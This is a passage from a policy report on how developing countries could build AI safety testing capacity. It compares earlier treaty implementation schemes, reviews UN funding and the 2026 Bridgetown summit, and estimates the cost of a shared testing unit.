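The agreement also encourages a "single window", one place where a trader can submit every document for customs, food inspection and other agencies. In Tamura, five ministries use paper forms, and two of them barely communicate with each other. The government puts the single window in category C, names a date in 2030, and tells other members that it needs software, equipment and training, which a donor agrees to pay for.

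If the donor withdraws in 2028, Tamura can ask for more time. If it still lacks the capacity when its date arrives, it can report this to the WTO's trade facilitation committee. A group of experts then examines the problem, and for a period other members cannot start a legal dispute over it. Tamura still has the duty, but it has an alternative to pretending to comply or breaking the rules.

One real member's timetable is similar to Tamura's. According to the WTO's database (2024), the member put 65.5 percent of its commitments in category A. Another 5.5 percent were in category B and already due, 11.8 percent were due by December 2026, and the remaining 17.2 percent depended on outside help, with dates up to December 2030.

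### What the trade figures measure

The overall implementation rate for the Trade Facilitation Agreement was 60.4 percent in June 2018, according to tralac's *WTO members take stock of progress on implementing Trade Facilitation Agreement*. Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* puts it at 87.4 percent in early 2026, and at 83.7 percent for developing and least developed members. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Advance Review of Trade Facilitation Agreement Implementation* gives an overall rate of 89 percent for mid-2026.

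A country can implement little of an agreement at first and still carry out most of it later. One member put only 8.4 percent of its commitments in category A, but the WTO (2026) lists 92.9 percent as implemented. If all members had faced the same early deadline, this one would have started out in breach of most of its commitments.

These rates are weaker evidence than they look, though, because they are based entirely on members' own reports to the WTO and do not measure whether lorries cross the border any faster. Members also choose their own dates, so a cautious government can get a perfect record by setting late dates for all its commitments. Another member's profile in the WTO database (2026) includes category C dates as late as December 2040. Comparing the 83.7 percent with the 22 percent of states that met the health deadline therefore does not show that flexible dates work four times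 as well.

Governments have used their freedom both to delay and to act early. By early 2026 members had submitted 364 requests for extensions, about three quarters of them for category C, so outside help, or the ability to use it, has often come later than planned. But 23 members had put about 160 measures in place ahead of schedule. The hardest work is still to come, since about a third of category C measures are due between 2026 and 2030. eTrade for all, an initiative that helps countries find support for digital trade, warns of persistent financial barriers and calls for more targeted help.

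Self-interest may also explain the progress. Faster customs clearance can attract trade and raise revenue, so some governments would have made these reforms without an agreement. They have less reason to act without one when a duty mainly protects people abroad, as a duty to warn about a dangerous AI model might.

### Nuclear power: capacity before the plant

Preparing for a first nuclear power plant is the clearest case of building capacity first. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Milestones approach describes what a country should have in place at each stage. It is voluntary and sets no deadline.

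In the first phase, a government studies whether nuclear power suits the country. This costs little, and the government may decide against nuclear power, as an IAEA official told Nuclear Engineering International. If it goes ahead, it spends the second phase preparing to order a plant. In the third, it builds the plant and prepares to operate it. A milestone at the end of each phase marks what the country should be able to do before it moves on.

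According to the IAEA, the guide covers 19 issues, including safety, finance, the electricity grid and radioactive waste, and lists actions for each phase. To set up a national regulator, a government might first work out which skills it will need, then pass a law and hire staff, and finally have those staff inspect the construction. The regulator therefore has years of practice before the reactor starts and can endanger people.

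A government can ask the IAEA to review its progress. The government first assesses itself and submits a report, and then a team of foreign and IAEA experts visits. A later mission can check whether it has followed their advice. The IAEA carried out 22 of these reviews in 16 states in the first eight years, according to its account of the service. It also uses the findings to "guide future assistance", as its brochure on the reviews explains. The biosafety projects, by contrast, began by offering every country much the same product.

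The United Arab Emirates is the standard example of success. It followed the approach and connected its first reactor to the grid in 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA updates SMR guidance for newcomer countries*. No one appears to have independently evaluated the approach as a whole. Counting reactors would be a poor way to evaluate it, because a government that stops after the first phase may have avoided building a plant it could not run safely.

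Wealth is again a strong alternative explanation. The Emirates could afford to hire experienced foreign specialists and buy reactors from a South Korean group that had built them before. A poorer country could follow the same guide and still run out of money. A nuclear plant also takes so long to build that a government has time to train its staff, whichever guide it uses.

Under the approach, a newcomer builds capacity before it takes on the danger but cooperates from the start, so the approach supports a strict capacity-first rule less than it might seem to. Its 19 issues include international safeguards, under which inspectors check that a country does not divert nuclear material to weapons. A newcomer therefore accepts some international duties while it prepares, and it also has foreign experts examine its work.

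### The five cases compared

| Case | Order | Deadline | Money | Result | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Regulations | Duty first | June 2012, with extensions | No dedicated fund at first | 42 of 193 states said they were ready in 2012 | Poor countries would have been late anyway |
| Cartagena Protocol | Duty, with early help for drafting | No common date | Projects for drafting and training | 121 countries had largely finished drafts, but there is no count of working systems | Some countries had little need for a system |
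| Montreal Protocol | Duty, with a delay and finance | 2010 for CFCs in developing countries | About $3.9 billion paid out | Every state joined, and CFC production almost ended | Substitutes, few producers and limits on trade |
| Trade Facilitation Agreement | Duty tied to capacity | Dates that members choose | Donor help for category C | 83.7 percent of commitments for developing and least developed members | Late dates, and reforms that pay for themselves |
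| Nuclear Milestones | Capacity first | None | National funds, with IAEA help | 22 reviews in 16 states, and a plant in the Emirates | Wealth and experienced foreign builders |

The results in the table are in different units, so they don't show which of the five orders worked best. Comparing the two WTO cases is fairer, because many of the same governments faced customs reform in both. The later agreement dealt with the main complaints about the earlier one, but the Uruguay Round has no comparable implementation rate to show how much difference this made.

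The biosafety and ozone treaties both offered poorer countries help early. The ozone fund paid for staff and equipment over many years, while most of the early biosafety money went into drafts and training. The ozone treaty also addressed an easier problem, but its national units show what a small government can maintain with continued funding for salaries.

### Where AI differs

AI has no agreed standard to comply with, and AI institutes are still working out why their scores for the same model differ. Health ministries, by contrast, had a list of core capacities, and ozone units could compare their country's imports with a limit in tonnes. A government could not sort its AI duties into categories A, B and C until someone had written them down, and a duty to "test advanced models adequately" would be too vague to sort. A government could name an office to handle warnings without a testing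 standard, but the health figures suggest that someone should check whether the office replies.

AI also changes much faster than the subjects of these treaties. The chemistry of CFCs stayed the same throughout the ten-year grace period, so a factory owner in 1990 could plan for 2010. A test of an AI system's hacking ability would probably be obsolete long before such a period ended. The IAEA published its nuclear guide in 2007 and first revised it in 2015, according to its review of its missions. AI guidance would need revising far more often, and countries that receive help would need support to keep up with it. This favours funding people, who can learn new methods, over funding a finished framework.

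Some duties are easier to arrange because there are few leading AI developers. As with CFCs, an agreement that changes what a few companies do could protect people in countries with no capacity. But CFC makers had substitutes to sell, and their customers could see that a refrigerator with the new coolant still worked. AI developers have no substitute that does the same job and is known to be safe. Most developing countries also could not put much pressure on a developer through trade restrictions like those in the ozone treaty.

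AI has few developers, but some of its dangers can appear in many countries. Testers in one country can discover for everyone that a model helps people build weapons, but a wave of chatbot fraud in Hausa is more like a disease outbreak, because people in Nigeria or Niger will probably notice it first. No instrument can detect such fraud from far away the way an air sample reveals a banned gas. Governments would depend on local police, banks and phone companies to report it, and on an official who knew what to do with the reports.

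## What AI safety capacity are developing states getting, and from whom?

Developing states can get training, and some can get language data or shared computing, but few programmes are designed to help them test AI models. The largest UN proposal, a fund of about $3 billion, still had no named donors in late November 2026. By a rough estimate, a small testing unit would cost a state half a million dollars a year, or under $200,000 each if ten states shared one. Money may therefore be less of an obstacle than finding and keeping good testers.

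### What officials cannot check

Suppose a Nigerian health ministry wants to buy a chatbot that advises pregnant women by phone in Yoruba, and the developer supplies a safety report based on tests in English. Leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6 percent of the time in English but more than 60 percent in Yoruba, according to a Gates Foundation report cited in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). A caller who describes heavy bleeding could get advice about something else, and the ministry would not learn of this risk from the developer's report.

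The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report, published in July, that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards may also fail to fit local habits. In the Panel's example, a filter built around American bank fraud might miss an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language. The Panel published a brief on capacity-building in November, the day before the Bridgetown summit. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary of it, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, people can bypass a model's protections more easily in some languages with little machine-readable text.

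Testing in every language is a distant goal. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the Panel reports an estimate that just over 1,000 have the social, digital and data foundations needed for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. For most of the others, testers would first have to collect text and recordings.

The ministry would also struggle to judge the developer's claims, because government experts mainly see data that developers choose to share. The Panel adds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. But a ministry in a rich country can usually hire a consultant or ask a university for help.

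Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, calls the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides". eTrade for all, which quotes her, lists evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting as areas where developing countries need help. Procurement may be the quickest to improve, since a ministry with no testers can still refuse to sign a contract until the developer shows test results in a local language such as Yoruba.

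Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cites World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That is about six teams per high-income country and one for every four low-income countries. Such a team would be the obvious one to call if an AI agent broke into a government's computers, but most low-income countries have none.

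Much of the harm in developing countries comes from ordinary AI tools, and tests of the newest models would not prevent it. The Panel reports that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that risks arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of the local context. A developing state therefore needs people who can test the products its citizens already use more than it needs people who can check whether an unreleased model could help build a weapon, which the British and American institutes already do.

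### Programmes and pledges

The UN supports a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which had 27 centres of excellence in five regions by November 2026, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). If all of them serve developing countries, there is about one centre for every five such countries. The number of centres is a poor measure of safety capacity, because a centre that teaches civil servants to use chatbots would count the same as one that tests hospital software.

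António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Proposals for its size have ranged from $1 billion to $3 billion. In New Delhi in February 2026, he asked for $3 billion for skills, data, affordable computing and "inclusive ecosystems", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. He did not mention safety testing. In November the target was still about $3 billion in initial pledges, and the Bridgetown hosts named no donors in their closing statement, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. If the fund has no donors, no state has yet gained a safety tester from it.

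China holds training workshops for officials from other countries, and in July 2026 the World AI Cooperation Organization was founded in Shanghai. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, as moving further apart. Developing states could gain if the two compete to offer them courses and computing. But each might hesitate to share sensitive test results with officials the other had trained.

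The larger developing countries get more invitations. At one summit that Brookings describes, France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in discussions that covered incident sharing. Countries such as Malawi and Laos were not included.

The best-documented help with testing itself has come in kind, through Britain's free software and the joint exercises that Kenya joined. A World Bank vice-president recommended practice with firms that test their own systems by attacking them, which would be excellent training for testers if somebody funded it.

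Some of the groundwork began without a programme. The Masakhane African Languages Hub started in 2019 without initial funding and is building AI tools for 50 of the most widely spoken African languages, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity*. Companies invest in languages with many paying customers, so languages with fewer depend on public money and philanthropy.

The largest funding plans are for building and using AI. Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, has proposed a $10 billion fund for frontier AI technology in Africa, which would anchor a wider $50 billion plan (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). The proposed $10 billion fund is more than three times the UN's target.

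### How much would pay for testing?

No published breakdown of these programmes appears to separate safety testing from everything else, so any estimate is partly a guess. If the UN fund reached $3 billion and was divided equally among the four purposes that Guterres named in February, each would get $750 million. If a tenth of the skills money trained testers and a tenth of the data money paid for test questions in local languages, testing would get $150 million, or 5 percent of the total. The rest would support adoption, computing and general skills.

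Even 5 percent may be too high, since the February list did not include testing. But Guterres spoke at Bridgetown about every country's capacity to test AI in local conditions, so the fund might give testing more weight if it ever opens.

General programmes also help testers indirectly. Research on absorptive capacity explains why an engineer who has learned to build a chatbot can learn to test one much faster than a colleague who has never used one. Providing computing power helps less, because testers can often send questions to a company's model from an ordinary laptop and need powerful computers mainly for downloadable models.

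Language data can be used both to improve AI models and to test them, but only with some care. Models may memorise the answers to published tests during training and then score well without having the ability being tested. The Panel notes that evaluators increasingly keep their questions private for this reason. A project with 2,000 questions in Hausa might publish 1,500 to help developers improve their models and keep the other 500 private for testing. If a model later did much better on the published questions than on the private ones, testers would suspect that it had memorised the published ones. Releasing all 2,000 would improve models in Hausa but leave the country without a reliable test.

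### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Before the summit, Gill described its aim as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure, and "not a treaty", according to Global Issues. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome, and no government signed a binding commitment.

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called on UN member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. They want governments to develop it within a year, Berliner Zeitung reports. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that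 every country can put these into practice. The plan therefore includes capacity-building from the start, as the ozone treaty did, but so far it has no funding.

Guterres was clearer about local testing than he had been in February, saying the summit could help every country gain the capacity to check whether AI systems work safely in local contexts. ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026) reports that he cited the Panel's new brief as evidence that countries are already closing gaps in their ability to evaluate AI across languages and cultures. He also wanted assessments that are comparable across countries, common terms, and shared lessons from serious incidents. None of these proposals obliges anyone to train testers or give them access to models.

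It is unclear who will take the call further. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat and the organisers expected Chinese experts, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from either government. Gill had pointed out, in an article with Renata Dwan, that both countries stayed out of earlier central safety initiatives. A framework without them could still help a ministry write a better contract, but it would do much less to get anyone access to a new model.

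Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to an AI company's models in an emergency, Mottley said yes, and that this had to be a condition of the sale. Barbados could write such a clause into its own contracts without waiting for the UN. But the switch would be of little use without at least one or two officials who understood the system well enough to notice an emergency and know which services would stop working when the model was turned off. A hospital that relied on the model for its appointments, for example, would need a plan for managing them without it.

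A small market also has little bargaining power. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued in a video message that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. If the EU did this, Barbados would benefit, because developers would be unlikely to write separate, weaker safeguards for a country of fewer than 300,000 people.

### The cost of a small testing unit

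Suppose a country hires five specialists to test six AI products a year in three national languages. The workload is based on the International Network's joint exercises. The prices are assumed round numbers, and pay in particular varies widely between countries.

To test each product in each language, the unit uses 600 chat questions and 156 agent tasks, about as many as the joint exercises used. Two native speakers mark every answer. If it takes three minutes to mark a chat answer and fifteen to read an agent's log, together they need 60 hours for the chat answers and 78 for the logs. Six products in three languages make 18 rounds, or 2,484 hours. At $15 an hour, that comes to about $37,000 a year.

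Developers usually charge for access by the token. The unit gives each product 40 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of a million tokens per attempt, because the joint exercises showed little benefit in going further. That uses up to 200 million tokens, and the language tests might take another 50 million. The unit budgets for four times as much in case tests go wrong, or a billion tokens per product. At $10 per million tokens, six products cost $60,000.

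If ten such states share a unit, it needs perhaps eight specialists instead of five, and ten times as many language tests. Each state also keeps one official at home who can interpret the results and get a ministry to act on them. In the state that works alone, one of the five specialists does this job.

| Yearly cost | One state alone | Ten states together | Share of each state |
|---|---|---|---|
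| Specialists, at $60,000 | $300,000 | $480,000 | $48,000 |
| Paid access to models | $60,000 | $168,000 | $17,000 |
| Native-speaker raters | $37,000 | $373,000 | $37,000 |
| Office, secure computers and travel | $100,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| One official in each capital | Included above | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $497,000 | $1,821,000 | $182,000 |

Sharing cuts each state's bill by 63 percent. The saving is well short of 90 percent because the ten states can't share every cost. They can all use one set of hacking tests, but they save nothing on raters because each state still needs people who speak its own languages. If the ten states had 15 languages between them instead of 30, the cost would fall further, to about $157,000 each.

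The result is most sensitive to pay. If competition from banks and foreign companies pushes good testers' pay to $150,000 a year, the cost rises to $947,000 for a state acting alone and to about $254,000 per state for those that share. The case for sharing is therefore strongest where specialists are hardest to hire.

The unit in this example could do the abridged review described earlier for Kenya's farming service. It would have no biologists to test whether models can help with weapons, no access to models before release, and no large computers of its own. Twelve such shared units, enough for 120 states, would cost about $22 million a year, or $109 million over five years. The five-year total is under 4 percent of the UN fund's target and less than the $150 million in the estimate above.

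### National or regional institutes

The Panel suggests that national and regional AI safety institutes, along with secondments for regulators, may help build capacity. Proposals for an African AI safety institute and the ASEAN AI Safety Network both take the regional approach.

A regional body has advantages that do not appear in the cost table. Countries gain influence by buying together. The body can also keep one large, private collection of test questions, so a country with two testers does not have to write its own. It can lend specialists too. If a ministry in Vientiane has to evaluate a medical chatbot next month, a specialist from elsewhere in the region could spend three weeks there helping with the evaluation and teaching the local staff.

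But a regional institute has to choose what to test first, and its members will want different things. One may worry about a spring election and another about mobile phone fraud. The host country, or whichever member pays the most, will probably get its way more often. National decisions may also lag behind the joint work, as they do with medicines in southern Africa. Such a delay would be worse for AI, because the developer might replace the model before the last country had decided.

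ASEAN is better placed than Africa to start. It has about as many members as the example, and one of them is Singapore, whose staff could run the technical tests from the start. The danger is that they would also choose the questions, much as European scientists in effect chose ASEAN's list of cosmetic ingredients. Shared languages would help less in Southeast Asia, since Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer and Burmese each need their own raters, although Malay and Indonesian are close enough to share some material.

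A single institute for the whole of Africa would have to serve more than 50 states and well over a thousand languages, which eight specialists could not do. Smaller groups of states with a common language look more realistic. Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and the eastern part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo could share tests in Swahili, and Kenya's staff have already written and marked some. A continental institute could then concentrate on what every group needs, such as hacking tests and negotiations with developers.

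A state that joins a regional institute still needs some expertise at home, so the example includes an official in each capital. The post costs $60,000, the largest item in each state's share, and a finance ministry looking for savings will be tempted to cut it. The country would then pay $122,000 a year for reports that might go unread. Training two people would be safer than relying on one, even if the second has other duties.

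Governments talk about sharing computing power more often than any other resource. At Bridgetown, participants discussed regional pools of the processors that run AI models, according to a Xinhua report cited by Berliner Zeitung. Such a pool would help a regional institute test downloadable models, but it would mostly serve universities and start-ups. An institute would be mistaken to delay hiring until the pool exists, since most of its early work would need people rather than processors.

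### Donors, departures and other priorities

Donors may leave before an institute can run without them. Most grants last one to three years, while institutions take a decade to build, according to Khaleej Times's description of a white paper from the Emirates Foundation and its partners. An institute on a three-year grant might spend the first year hiring and the second learning, and by the end of the third its best testers would be applying for other jobs. Donors also tend to fund work on the risks that worry them, so a foundation concerned about biological weapons could leave a country with skilled people who had never looked at mobile-money fraud.

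The white paper lists independent evaluation among the things philanthropy should fund, because markets and governments do not. Philanthropic funding may be right for the first few years, but a government that pays the salaries itself and uses outside money for training and equipment will still have its staff when the grant ends. In the example, five salaries come to $300,000, which is a large sum for a very poor country, but a foreign donor is not the only possible source.

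Trained staff may leave even if funding continues. Suppose two of the five specialists leave every year and a replacement needs a year to become useful. The unit then always has two beginners, so it pays for five people and gets the work of about three. If the only person who understands the hacking tests leaves, the unit may have to stop running them. A shared unit of eight would be less fragile, because it could lose three people a year and still have five experienced ones. The Panel mentions retention programmes, regional residencies and joint doctorates as possible remedies. All are slow, and a doctorate at a foreign university can just as easily lead a specialist to leave.

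When a tester leaves for a local bank, the country still gets some benefit, since the bank will probably use AI more safely. A government could even plan for this by hiring people for three years and staying in touch afterwards. The government loses much more if testers emigrate.

The strongest objection to this spending is that poor countries have more urgent uses for half a million dollars a year, such as paying nurses. AI tools often depend on such basic services to be useful. In India, an AI tool has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but the Panel explains that it prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat the patients it identified. Testing the tool would have achieved little in a district with no eye clinic.

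How much testing a country needs therefore depends on how much AI it uses. A government that runs no AI services has little reason to set up a five-person testing unit, and might do better with one official who reads other countries' test results. But citizens also use chatbots that no ministry has contracted for. Reportedly, one in four chatbot conversations is about health or wellness, and some people will ask about a sick child because the nearest clinic is a day's walk away. These users are among those with the most to lose from a bad answer in their own language.

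Pressure to spread AI quickly makes the choice harder. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was sometimes moving "faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster in the global South, allAfrica reports. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in faster adoption, though slow adoption does deprive people of real benefits if the tools work. The sensible rule is to link spending on safety to spending on adoption. A government that spends $20 million on AI services could set aside 2 percent, or $400,000, for testing them. That would almost pay for the unit in the example.

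### How to measure AI safety capacity

Governments and donors will want to know whether these efforts are working. An index based on training courses, published tools and computers would reward the wrong things, although these are the easiest to count and would allow countries to be ranked quickly and cheaply. A country could climb the ranking by training 5,000 people to write better prompts, without gaining anyone who can find a fault in a model. According to UNIN, the Panel's brief makes a similar point, that computing, models and training numbers give only part of the picture. Expertise, relevant data, working institutions and the ability to evaluate and govern AI systems also matter.

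The World Bank's count of incident response teams is a better measure of capacity because it records whether anyone has the job of responding. But a team can exist only on paper. Experience with the health rules suggests that someone should check whether the team responds to incidents, and that governments should not grade their own AI institutes.

A practical test would be more informative. It would measure separately how well an institute finds faults and how well it avoids false alarms. An outside team could build 20 faults into a downloadable model, including some that appear only in a national language, and give the institute a month to find them. If the institute reported 15 faults and 12 were real, it would have found 60 percent of the faults, and 80 percent of its reports would be correct. A second institute might find 16 but also report 24 that do not exist, which would waste the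 developer's time and soon damage the institute's credibility.

The examiners could then track the government's response to one of the real faults, recording how many days passed before a ministry changed its settings, warned its users or stopped the service. An institute that finds every fault but cannot reach the right official would score badly at this stage, while a country with no testers could score well if it acted quickly on a foreign warning. Scoring the two stages separately would help a donor decide whether the country needs an engineer or a better procedure.

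Such an examination would take more effort than counting courses. The examiners would need new faults every time, raters in each language, and a model similar to those people use. Institutes might also start practising for the examination, as schools do. But a regional body could run it for all its members every two years. The results would give the UN fund a way, which it currently lacks, to tell after its first grants whether a country can do anything new.
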